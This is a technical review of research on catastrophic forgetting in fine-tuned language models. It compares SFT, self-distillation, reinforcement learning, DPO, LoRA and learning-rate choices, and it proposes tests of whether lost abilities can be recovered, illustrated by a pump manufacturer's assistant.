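Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained the same text model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With SFT, the score on each task dropped quickly once training moved to the next. They also tested self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees a worked example and the student answers without it. The self-distilled model learned each task and largely kept the earlier ones. The published curves are rescaled so that 0 is the original model's score and 1 is the best score either method reached, so they don't show the losses in ordinary points.

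Shenfeld and colleagues did run IFEval, but they report it only for models trained on a single task. The original model scored 74.3%:

| Task trained on | IFEval after SFT | IFEval after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 35.3 | 66.8 |
| Tool use | 49.8 | 71.9 |
| Medical questions | 56.6 | 72.3 |

The three SFT losses total 81 points, but the model started with only 74, so the losses would have to overlap or shrink if the three rounds were run in sequence. These figures can't show where the score would end up. It could fall far below 35%, or a later task with longer answers could restore some of it.

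### Why losses might build up, level off or reverse

Reusing the same training answers can make an ability fragile without any visible loss at first. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) showed this for mathematical reasoning in a pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The training used a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model and adjusted while its original parameters stay fixed.

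Sheikh trained three versions of a model on its own correct solutions, with the same number of updates for each. The first version used 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second used 4,480 solutions once each. The third used the same 579 problems as the first about eight times each, but with a different correct solution each time. All three then solved about 95% of the test problems.

Sheikh then trained all three versions for one pass on 8,544 everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The version trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two did not decline. The third version had been trained on the same few problems just as often, so the damage must have come from repeating the text of the solutions. Sheikh found that the effect went in the same direction in repeat runs and in other models, but its size varied almost fivefold in a harsher test.

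The pump firm could easily make a similar mistake. If its general data consist of a few hundred answers that the engineers reuse every quarter, instruction following might look fine after the January round and then break in April. This is conjecture, because in Sheikh's experiment general instructions damaged mathematical reasoning, whereas at the firm domain training would damage instruction following.

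Two remedies partly worked. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss in the ordinary instruction stage, but not in a harsher one. Replaying a small share of the earlier solutions (6.25% of each batch) removed nearly all of the extra loss in a gentler stage. Sheikh suggests that repetition enlarges the adapter's matrices, which makes every later update move the model further. The measured updates did move the weights about 1.6 times as far, but the experiment didn't test whether this caused the loss.

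Another possible cause is a loss of variety. When a model trains on its own accepted answers, the common kinds of answer become more common and the rare ones disappear. Wu and colleagues found that sampled solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over successive rounds. They suspected that this loss of variety also explained the poorer results on algebra, but did not test this.

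One of Sheikh's controls is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because it made a model's output more predictable without making the model much more fragile. The control model trained for a single pass on unusually predictable solutions. Its probabilities shifted three quarters as far as those of the model trained on repeated solutions, but in later training it lost less than two points more than the ordinary version.

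Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can also make it drift from its starting point. Thinking Machines found that this weakened instruction following at any practical learning rate. Its tentative explanation is that a batch of answers never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so each update shifts the model a little. The stored answers then no longer come from the current model, and further training on them adds to the error.

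Two experiments show that training can go worse when a model's teacher follows its latest version too closely. Sick and colleagues reached 47.7 on MMLU with their usual teacher, a slow-moving average of recent students. When the teacher was a copy of the latest student, the score was 38.1, barely above the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that copying the current student made training unstable. Using the frozen original model as the teacher kept training stable, but the student learned less.

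Both results describe what happens during training, not between quarterly rounds. A similar problem could still arise if the pump engineers have each quarter's model write the general answers used to train the next one. Once the January model has become terse, training the April model on its answers would make that model terse too. No experiment here tests this over several rounds.

The effect of resetting the learning rate is also conjecture. In the Thinking Machines curves, IFEval scores recovered a little as the learning rate fell. A new round that starts at the full rate might undo that recovery, but the company didn't run a second round of document training.

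Sheikh's results suggest that, for this model at least, the peak learning rate matters more than the shape of the schedule or the number of updates. A schedule that rose gradually and then decayed left the version with repeated solutions at 86.2%, almost the same as a constant rate. Tripling the rate lowered it to 59.3% after 20 updates. At the original rate, the extra loss was about 10 to 13 points whether training lasted for 20 updates or a full pass through the data.

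That plateau shows that a loss can level off within a run. There is also reason to expect some levelling between rounds. Among the models Shi and colleagues trained, those whose answers shrank more tended to lose more on IFEval (rank correlation 0.77), and one round had already brought answers down to roughly the length of the training examples. A second round with equally short examples could hardly shorten the model's answers much further, so any loss due to brevity might come mostly in the first round. By the same reasoning, a round with long, detailed examples might reverse some of that loss. No multi-round experiment has tested either prediction.

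### An experiment the firm could run

The pump firm's engineers could learn how their own model behaves without waiting a year. They could divide the documents they already have into four batches and run three series of training from the same original model. In the first series, they would train on one batch per round, each time continuing from the previous round's model. The second would be the same but with a fixed share of general data in every round. In the third, they would return to the original model each round and train it on all the batches so far.

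The same tests would follow every round. Comparing the first two series would show whether general data slow the loss or only postpone it. Comparing the pump-only series with the one that restarts would show how much damage comes from building each model on the last, as in the image experiment. Each series should run at least twice with different random seeds, because Sheikh's results varied widely between runs of the same design.

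## Finding out whether an ability is gone or only unused

Suppose the pump firm's April model scores 12 points lower on IFEval than the original model. The engineers can tell from the score that the model follows instructions less often, but not whether it has lost the ability to follow them. If the ability is still there, a small amount of training may bring it back. Otherwise, the firm has to teach it again, and starting over from the original model might be cheaper.

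Most experiments on this question examine a model during or after a single training run. None tests an assistant after several rounds of training on one domain.

### What each explanation predicts

There are three main explanations for a loss. Training may have erased the ability. The model may still have it but apply the domain's answer habits everywhere, so that a request for a letter gets the kind of reply that suits a question about seals. Or the training answers may have taught the model an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which it uses badly. These lead to different predictions:

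| Explanation | Where scores should fall | What should bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is erased | On every test that needs the ability, however the test is scored | About as much training as a model needs to learn it for the first time |
| Domain habits have spread | On tests where the answer should look unlike a domain answer | A reminder of the old kind of answer, such as a few examples |
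| The reasoning style is unfamiliar | On problems that need long working, most of all the hardest | The original model's own first steps, or a few of its own answers |

One model can suffer from all three at once, so the aim is to find out which accounts for most of the loss.

### Short answers to every request

The fine-tuning on short factual answers that Shi and colleagues carried out is the clearest case of spreading habits. These are the averages over their six combinations of model and domain:

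| Test | Change in score (points) | Median answer before (words) | Median answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU (probabilities of answer options) | −0.4 | None written | None written |

Scores fell sharply on every task where the model had to write an answer. A 42-word solution to a mathematics problem has little room for intermediate steps. On BIG-Bench Hard, a program could not extract a result from 45% of answers, up from 6%, so some of the apparent loss of reasoning was a failure to use the expected format. The steady MMLU score is evidence that the model kept its factual knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model can still follow instructions.

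Across 60 models trained with ten methods, those whose answers shortened more also tended to lose more on IFEval (rank correlation 0.77). Methods that keep answers long also differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that shorter answers cause the loss.

Missed length requirements explain only part of the drop in IFEval scores. Many of the prompts ask for a certain length, which short answers can miss, but the pass rate on length instructions fell only from 59% to 48%. It fell from 90% to 35% on formats such as lists and sections, from 90% to 13% on required opening or closing phrases, and from 100% to 24% on required content such as a postscript. Even a very short answer has room for a postscript. The models had apparently learned to state the answer and stop, leaving out other things the user had asked for.

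Answers of about the original length often failed too. On prompts that the original models had passed, the fine-tuned models wrote 28 answers between 80% and 125% of the original length, and 43% of these failed. In another comparison, when Shi and colleagues mixed in general answers from a public dataset, the models' mathematics solutions kept their original length, but accuracy still fell by 4.3 points.

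Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, but a habit learned in domain training can also remove this stage. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), Qwen3-14B quickly stopped producing valid working after training on chemistry examples that contained none, even though its chemistry score improved.

### Another model's way of reasoning

In May 2026, researchers described a different pattern of loss. They trained models on a teacher model's answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat prompts. The trained models mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some got much worse at mathematics, especially on harder problems.

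This is hard to explain if all forgetting has a single cause, since IFEval scores fell the most in Shi's experiments. The training data probably explain the difference. Answers to general chat prompts vary in length and format, so training on them is less likely to make a model terse.

A weak teacher can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a similar result on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Qwen3.5-4B kept more of its score after training on its own rewrites of a set of answers than after training on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger Qwen model, preserved the score about as well as Qwen3.5-4B's own. The loss seems to depend on how close the training text is to the way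 the model already writes.

The May researchers then checked whether training had damaged the model in general. They put one of two labels in the system prompt of every training example. Examples labelled "mode A" used the student's own answers, and those labelled "mode B" used the teacher's. After training, the model did mathematics as well as before in mode A but worse in mode B. The same parameters produced both results, so this model still had the ability when it did worse.

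But half of the model's training consisted of its own answers, which may have protected the ability. The two-mode test shows that a model can lose an ability in one context and keep it in another, but not that a model trained only on a teacher's answers also keeps it.

Two other tests did use models trained only on a teacher's answers, with a small Llama model as the teacher. In one, the researchers briefly trained the damaged models on general chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. Most of the lost mathematical ability usually returned quickly, although the prompts were unrelated to the mathematics tests. However, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters recovered only partly when the researchers had trained all its parameters rather than a small adapter.

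The other test was prefilling, which means writing the beginning of an answer and letting the model continue. The researchers gave the damaged Qwen model openings from the original Qwen model's solutions. An opening gives away part of the solution, so some improvement would prove little without a comparison. When Llama models received the same openings, the damaged Qwen model improved much faster than they did, so it could evidently still reason in its old style when given an opening.

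In a small variation on these experiments, models trained on their own answers written in the voice of a pirate lost little or no mathematical ability but scored lower on IFEval, which tests instruction following. This shows that instruction following can decline without a similar loss in reasoning. The quick recoveries were in mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence that lost instruction following would return as easily.

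### A theorem prover that stopped using tools

Goedel-Prover-V2, a model for formal mathematics, is a more extreme case. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general assistant, on about 1.8 million examples. The model mostly writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the model.

The specialised model had almost stopped calling tools, even when its instructions told it to. Calling a tool means writing a request that another program can carry out, such as a database search. On one part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of this skill, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% and the specialised model scored 4.6%.

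Chung and colleagues then trained the specialised model on 100 examples of searching Lean's theorem library and using the results in a proof. The examples contained no weather services, file systems or other tools from the leaderboard, but the score rose to 83.8%, a recovered fraction of 93%. The score was no higher with more examples, at 83.5% with 1,000 and 80.2% with 18,000. A later version of the prover, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, rose from 18.1% to 85.8% with the same 100 examples.

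The repair involved more training than a single pass through 100 examples. The researchers selected the examples for quality and repeated each one 128 times, which amounts to about 50 parameter updates. Qwen3-32B had written the tool-using part of each example, so the specialised model was trained on the behaviour of the model it came from.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the training suppressed the ability but did not destroy it. Recovery did not grow in proportion to the data, practice with one tool carried over to others, and the model showed some awareness of tools. They argue that the results would have been the opposite if the ability were gone.

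The transfer to unrelated tools is good evidence, though the formats had more in common than the paper suggests. It contrasts the XML-style calls used in training with the leaderboard's JSON, but the training prompt in its appendix specifies a JSON object inside XML tags. The evidence about awareness is weaker because it comes from blending the weights of the specialised and original models, and the original may have supplied the awareness. A comparison with a similar model that had never learned to call tools would help most, because 100 good examples might teach that model a lot too.

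The repair also did not fully restore an important part of the skill, which is knowing when not to call a tool. The leaderboard includes requests for which no available tool is suitable, and the right response is to call nothing. Qwen3-32B got 80.0% of these right, compared with 21.7% for the model repaired with 100 examples and 49.2% for the one repaired with 18,000. Every training example used a tool, so the model probably learned to call one whenever it could. If the pump firm's assistant had the same problem, it might search the parts database when a customer only wanted to say thank you.

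### When a hidden ability becomes a lost one

An ability that is recoverable early in training can be gone later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed this change in a very small model. They pretrained it on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then trained it on English alone. Well before 100 updates, it had almost stopped writing French.

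At several points, the researchers trained a copy of the model on bilingual text again and measured how quickly it recovered its French. The copy from update 100 recovered almost at once. Copies from update 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training as a model that had only ever seen English. The comparison with the English-only model makes the result informative because it shows how long French takes to learn from scratch.

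Using an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues also found that the two stages depend differently on the learning rate, η. They used the Adam optimiser, which changes each parameter by roughly η per update. Over t updates, a parameter moves about ηt if the updates all push it in the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random. The number of updates needed to move a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

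The measurements matched both formulas. The unwanted output disappeared in a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the internal representations behind it decayed in a time proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour would take about ten times as many updates to disappear, but the underlying ability would last about a hundred times as long. The results come from toy models whose new training data were a narrower version of the old, so they don't show how many updates a commercial assistant can take before its losses become permanent.

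For facts, there is evidence from a larger model, the open OLMo 2 1B. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on new facts about real products, and its recall of older facts fell and never recovered. They then subtracted the largest single component of the change that training had made to each weight matrix, and the model could again recall most of the old facts. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect.

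Recovering an ability by subtraction is better evidence that it was hidden than recovering it through further training, because subtraction can't teach the model anything. But the model also lost some recall of the new facts. Palit and colleagues describe forgetting as a mixture of a shared shift, which hides many memories at once and can reverse, and a slow erosion of individual memories. A single accuracy score can't distinguish between the two.

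### Tests the firm can run

The easiest test uses answers the engineers have already saved. For each IFEval prompt, they can divide the length of the new model's answer by the length of the original model's answer, then check which types of instruction now fail. If most answers have shrunk to the length of a pump answer and the failures are mostly missing lists and closing phrases, habits learned in domain training are the likely cause.

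But normal length doesn't rule out a problem. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes a case where ordinary SFT produced the longest answers of all the methods tested but much lower accuracy, because the model copied the long monologues in its training data.

The engineers should run these tests on the finished model from each round, because scores can dip partway through a run, as they did for Thinking Machines. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), pretrained models trained on long mathematical solutions first got worse on IFEval and other outside tests, then improved beyond their starting scores as training continued.

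Next, the engineers can try prefilling. They take prompts that the original model passed and the new one fails, supply the first dozen words of the original's answer, and let the new model finish. They should count only instructions that the opening doesn't already help satisfy. This rules out a lowercase rule if the opening is in lowercase, but not a required closing sentence, which the new model must still write itself. If it now adds that sentence, it can still follow the instruction. This adapts a test from mathematics, and nobody appears to have measured how well it works for instruction following.

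The engineers can also sample many answers to each failed prompt at a temperature above zero. If a model follows an instruction with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and 64 attempts, that is about 96%, so the test can find an ability that the model rarely uses. Some successes may be chance, however, since a short answer will often satisfy a rule against commas anyway. The engineers can check for this by sampling the same prompts without the instruction and measuring how often the answers still comply.

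In the May experiments, the gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original narrowed as the researchers allowed more attempts at each mathematics problem, but it didn't close even at 64 attempts. A model that sometimes succeeds may therefore still have lost some of its ability.

The most informative test is a short recovery run on a copy of the damaged model. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. A model learned to answer questions about a group of invented people, then trained on questions about new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained it on half of the first group and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained it at the 150-update point, and to 96% when they did so after all the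 later training. The model could not have worked out facts about the second half from facts about the first, so it must have kept them.

Testing instruction following needs more care, because practice with some instructions can teach a model to follow others. The engineers could train a copy of the damaged model for a few dozen updates on the original model's answers to general prompts, then test it on types of instruction not in those prompts. They should give the same training to a model that never had the skill, such as the pretrained version of the original, if its developer published one. If the copy improves much faster, the damaged model probably kept much of the ability.

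Without a comparison to an untrained model, quick recovery doesn't prove that an ability survived, because some skills are quick to learn from scratch. For example, an untrained model learned the simplest rules in Luo's artificial grammar in very few updates. A fine-tuned model took longer because it first had to undo the behavior it had learned in fine-tuning.

Quick recovery on one test also doesn't prove that related behaviour has returned, as the prover's unnecessary tool calls show. Zheng and colleagues also restored a Llama model's refusals of harmful requests from 0% to about 99% with ten examples. A model that had learned to refuse everything would get a similar score, so a test of whether a model has regained limits on its behaviour has to include requests it should accept.

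A repair that works in January could fail by October. Luo's model could recover its French easily after 100 updates on English but hardly at all after 1,000. Each round adds more updates, and the same kind of drift may build up across rounds, so the engineers would need to repeat the recovery run every few rounds to check whether the repair still works.

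## Choosing a training method and step size that forget less

Before the pump engineers add any general data, they choose a training method, a learning rate and how many parameters to train, all of which affect how much the model forgets. They could also keep the original model in service and have it write the final answers, using the specialised model's answers as drafts. The evidence on all of these options comes from single training runs, so it doesn't show whether an advantage in January would last until October.

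### Where the training text comes from

SFT and reinforcement learning both make some answers more probable, but they get those answers from different places. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x, and let E stand for an average over the training data. SFT minimises

L(SFT) = −E[log π(y | x)], where y comes from a fixed set of example answers.

Reinforcement learning minimises

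L(RL) = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], where y comes from the current model.

The advantage, A(x, y), is an answer's score relative to the model's other answers to the same question, as in GRPO. Training makes answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is which seal kit fits a certain pump. In SFT, the engineers supply the answer "Kit 40B", and each update makes those exact words more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers, a program checks which ones name the right kit, and training reinforces those in whatever wording the model used. If the model normally explains its answer in two sentences, this reward does not penalize the explanation.

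But reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. If kit 40B first appeared in the April manual, all eight answers will probably be wrong and get the same score. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning is therefore better for teaching skills, such as diagnosing a fault from its symptoms, than for teaching new facts. The experiments that favour it used tasks for which models could already produce some right answers.

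### What reinforcement learning preserves

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen assistants on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, where the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning, and for SFT they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. They measured the average drop in performance on tasks outside the training task, including harder mathematics and two safety tests.

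| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
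| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT damaged general chat even more. On AlpacaEval, a judge model preferred the original Qwen model's answers to GPT-4's 36.5% of the time. That rate fell to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown, but only to 34.6% after GRPO.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers, weights them by advantage, and usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, forgetting stayed about the same except in instruction-tuned Llama models. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't estimate advantages, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot far less than those trained with SFT.

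*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the same question on a small Qwen model learning chemistry. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on stored pairs of good and bad answers caused about as much as SFT. Both papers therefore attribute most of the benefit to on-policy text, and reject an earlier suggestion by Lai and colleagues that it comes from how GRPO calculates advantages.

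The answers don't have to be completely fresh. Chen and colleagues had the current Qwen model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and SFT on them reached about the same target score as training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. When the starting model instead wrote all the answers once, before training, SFT on the correct ones still caused severe forgetting. Writing new answers for each pass is easier to set up than reinforcement learning, but the pump firm would still need a reliable way to check them, and it would have the same difficulty with facts that the model has never seen.

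### Distance from the starting model

On-policy training may cause less forgetting because it changes the model's answers less. Shenfeld and colleagues propose as a general rule that the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on questions from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks. If that is right, the pump firm could estimate how much worse the model has become at writing letters and poems by measuring the divergence on pump questions alone.

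A small example shows how two models can be equally accurate but differ in how far they have moved. Suppose a question has two correct answers. The old model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for wrong answers. One way to make the model always right is to remove the wrong answers and rescale the other two, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. The divergence, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

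KL(new, old) = 0.625 ln(0.625/0.5) + 0.375 ln(0.375/0.3) = 0.22.

Another way is to always give the second answer. That also scores 100%, but KL(new, old) is ln(1/0.3) = 1.20.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that rescaling is the smallest change, by this measure, that makes the model always right. They also show that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward trains the model towards the rescaled probabilities at every step. Under idealised conditions, which real neural networks generally don't meet, this produces the always-correct model closest to the starting one. SFT moves the model towards the example answers, however far they are from what it would have written. If the engineers always write the second answer, SFT will move the model the larger distance.

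KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The proof uses KL(new, old), which averages over the new model's answers. Both papers predict forgetting with KL(old, new), which averages over the old model's answers. In the example, KL(old, new) is infinite for both new models because each gives some of the old model's answers a probability of zero. It would be 0.43 for the rescaled model if that model kept 1% for wrong answers, and 2.20 for the other model if that one kept 1% for wrong answers and 1% for the first answer. With these changes, KL(old, new) ranks the two models in the same order as KL(new, old).

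The strongest evidence in *RL's Razor* comes from a very small network that learned to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so there were many ways to be fully accurate. The paper measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL(old, new) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one based on KL(new, old) explained 93%. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 58% at most.

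The researchers also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. After SFT on these labels, the network forgot less than it did after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the training answers matter more than the algorithm, at least in a toy network. In Qwen 2.5 3B, KL(old, new) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, averaged over six tests that included IFEval.

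Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(old, new) and forgetting across their models, tasks and methods. A straight line would therefore explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every case they list, as the rule predicts. The rule was much less reliable for comparing SFT on the model's own earlier answers with SFT on the larger model's answers. In four of six comparisons, the version with the larger KL forgot less. For example, a small Qwen model trained on MMLU lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 and 11.9 points with a KL of 9.2.

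Some of the disagreement may come from combining unlike tasks. KL values after SFT were in the hundreds or more on Countdown but never above about 61 on the other two tasks. The drops were of similar size on all three, so one straight line can't fit them all well. Combining tasks doesn't explain the reversals within a single task, but some of those could be noise, because each KL estimate used only 100 examples.

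For the pump firm, KL is a useful warning sign but a poor way to choose between two similar SFT recipes. The engineers could sample a few hundred answers to pump questions from the original model, then calculate each answer's log probability under the original and new models. The average difference, log π(old) − log π(new), estimates KL(old, new). A large increase after a training round would be a reason to test the model more thoroughly, but a small one wouldn't justify skipping IFEval.

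Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting when it has to change a model a lot. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented a new skill. A method resembling reinforcement learning moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged. When the target was further away, the first curve began to change too.

### Preference training, and rewards that ignore format

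DPO doesn't use on-policy text, yet it also forgets much less than SFT. For a preferred answer y⁺, a rejected answer y⁻ and the frozen starting model π₀, its loss is

L(DPO) = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))]).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Once the model favours the better answer by clearly more than the starting model did, the loss is close to zero and the pair has little further effect. SFT, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the example answer until it reaches 1.

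Thede and colleagues compared SFT and DPO with the same number of examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size. The average change across CapTrack's measures was −12.66% after SFT, which they call instruction fine-tuning, and −2.71% after DPO. They suggest that the frozen reference model limits how much DPO changes the model. This would fit the result in *RL's Razor*, where the method that used stored pairs had no reference model and caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

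This comparison couldn't match the training data exactly, because SFT needs model answers and DPO needs preference pairs. General examples also made up half of the main SFT mix and 60% of the main preference mix, so the results don't show how either method would behave on pump documents alone.

DPO and SFT also teach different things. In the main experiments, DPO improved legal test scores more than SFT in five of seven models, but SFT did better in all seven on a medical test of whether a text describes a cause or only a correlation. A judge preferred the DPO models' medical advice to the original models' 69% to 89% of the time, but preferred the SFT models' advice only 9% to 42% of the time. This is unsurprising because the DPO data included preferences about medical advice. A firm with pairs of good and bad service replies could use DPO to improve its model's replies, but it shouldn't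 expect DPO to teach the contents of a new manual as well as SFT would. Running DPO after SFT can also reverse some of the forgetting.

Forgetting also depends on the starting model. After SFT on the legal mix, instruction-following scores fell by 13.5% in Llama models but only 2.1% in Qwen and 2.9% in Gemma.

Thede and colleagues also trained three medium-sized models with GRPO on about 41,000 legal examples, using a reward model for legal answers. The average loss was about 4%, close to DPO's, but the Llama model lost considerably more on instruction tasks, especially following instructions and keeping to output formats.

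The reward may be responsible. If it measures only whether a legal answer is good, it does not reinforce answering in three bullet points or producing a readable data file. The pump firm could include some format requirements in its pump questions and reward only correct answers that meet them. It would then have to hold out other kinds of instruction for testing.

### A smaller learning rate

The learning rate is the easiest of these choices to change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate could greatly reduce the loss of general ability while keeping performance in the target domain about the same, though it did not remove the loss in every case.

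In other experiments, lowering the learning rate hurt performance on the target task more. Chen and colleagues trained models on their own earlier answers at rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models scored lower on the target task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. When Thede and colleagues varied the rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001 for a Llama model, every increase improved performance on legal tasks and worsened forgetting.

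These results are compatible if some domains require less change to the model than others. A higher learning rate may add only damage when the model reaches its best domain score early, but if the model is still learning at the end of training, a lower rate also reduces domain performance. The pump firm can't know which case applies without trying several rates.

Lowering the learning rate probably won't make ordinary SFT forget as little as reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* compared the two across many settings, and reinforcement learning still gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The lowest SFT rate it tried for language models was 0.00001, so a lower rate might have done better. However, Chen and colleagues trained their larger models with SFT at 0.000005, and the Llama model still lost 28 to 39 points on other tasks.

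The engineers should compare rates at similar domain scores, since a model that has learned nothing will also have forgotten nothing. Suppose they need at least 85% on the pump quiz and get these invented results:

| Learning rate | Pump quiz | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 88% | 68% |
| 0.000003 | 87% | 75% |
| 0.000001 | 79% | 79% |

The middle rate is the best choice because it loses one point on the quiz but gains seven on IFEval. The lowest rate might catch up on the quiz with more passes through the data, but its IFEval score could also fall, so the engineers should run IFEval again after the extra training.

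Smaller steps may matter more over several rounds of training. If assistants behave like the toy models that Luo and colleagues studied, smaller steps could keep damage repairable for much longer, even where they don't prevent the model's behaviour from changing.

Lin and colleagues also developed a method called Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR). In ordinary SFT, every token in an example answer counts equally. A reweighting method instead minimises

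L = −Σ wₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens),

where wₜ sets how much token t counts. TALR balanced domain gains and general ability better than several alternatives, including LoRA and averaging the model's weights before and after training. No method removed the trade-off completely. They recommend trying a small learning rate first and adding TALR if that isn't enough.

Reweighting tokens doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues tested another such method, DFT, on short factual answers. It raised scores on the new facts by 2.9 points and lowered scores across general tests by 30.6 points. Both results were worse than those of ordinary SFT.

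### Training fewer parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Sheikh used, limits how a model can change. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in a weight matrix W, whereas LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A:

W(new) = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so LoRA trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W contains. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

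LoRA often forgets less, but much of the reason may be that it learns less. Shi and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning across three small models and two domains:

| Method | Gain on new facts (points) | Average loss on five general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA halved the forgetting but learned only a third as much. It lost about 2.7 points for each point gained, while full fine-tuning lost 1.8. For example, SmolLM3 answered 83 of 512 questions correctly before training on biomedical facts. Full fine-tuning raised this to 190 but lowered general scores by an average of 43.0 points. LoRA raised it to 112 and lowered general scores by an average of 15.6 points.

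These ratios don't prove that LoRA is less efficient. Both methods ran for 300 updates, and a model may learn to give short answers well before it learns many facts. If full fine-tuning had stopped at a gain of five points, it might have done just as much damage as LoRA. A fair test would compare the two methods after they have learned the same amount.

Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the rank. Higher ranks improved legal performance but caused more forgetting. The pump firm can therefore use LoRA to limit forgetting, but should check how much its model has learned before attributing any reduction in forgetting to LoRA.

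LoRA has another advantage, which these scores don't measure. If the engineers keep the adapter separate, they can switch it off and get the original model back exactly. They could use the adapter for pump questions and turn it off for letters. Switching doesn't help with a request that needs both the new pump knowledge and the original model's instruction following, such as explaining a new seal in exactly three bullet points.

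### Letting the original model write the answer

SFT-as-context, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2026, handles requests of that kind without further training. The fine-tuned model first answers the question. The original model then receives the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

They tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models in mathematics, programming and nutrition. These are some of the average results:

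| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Original using the fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| IFEval, programming models | 75.0% | 45.1% | 74.8% |
| Nutrition estimates in English (average error, lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
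| Replies in the language of a non-English meal description | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

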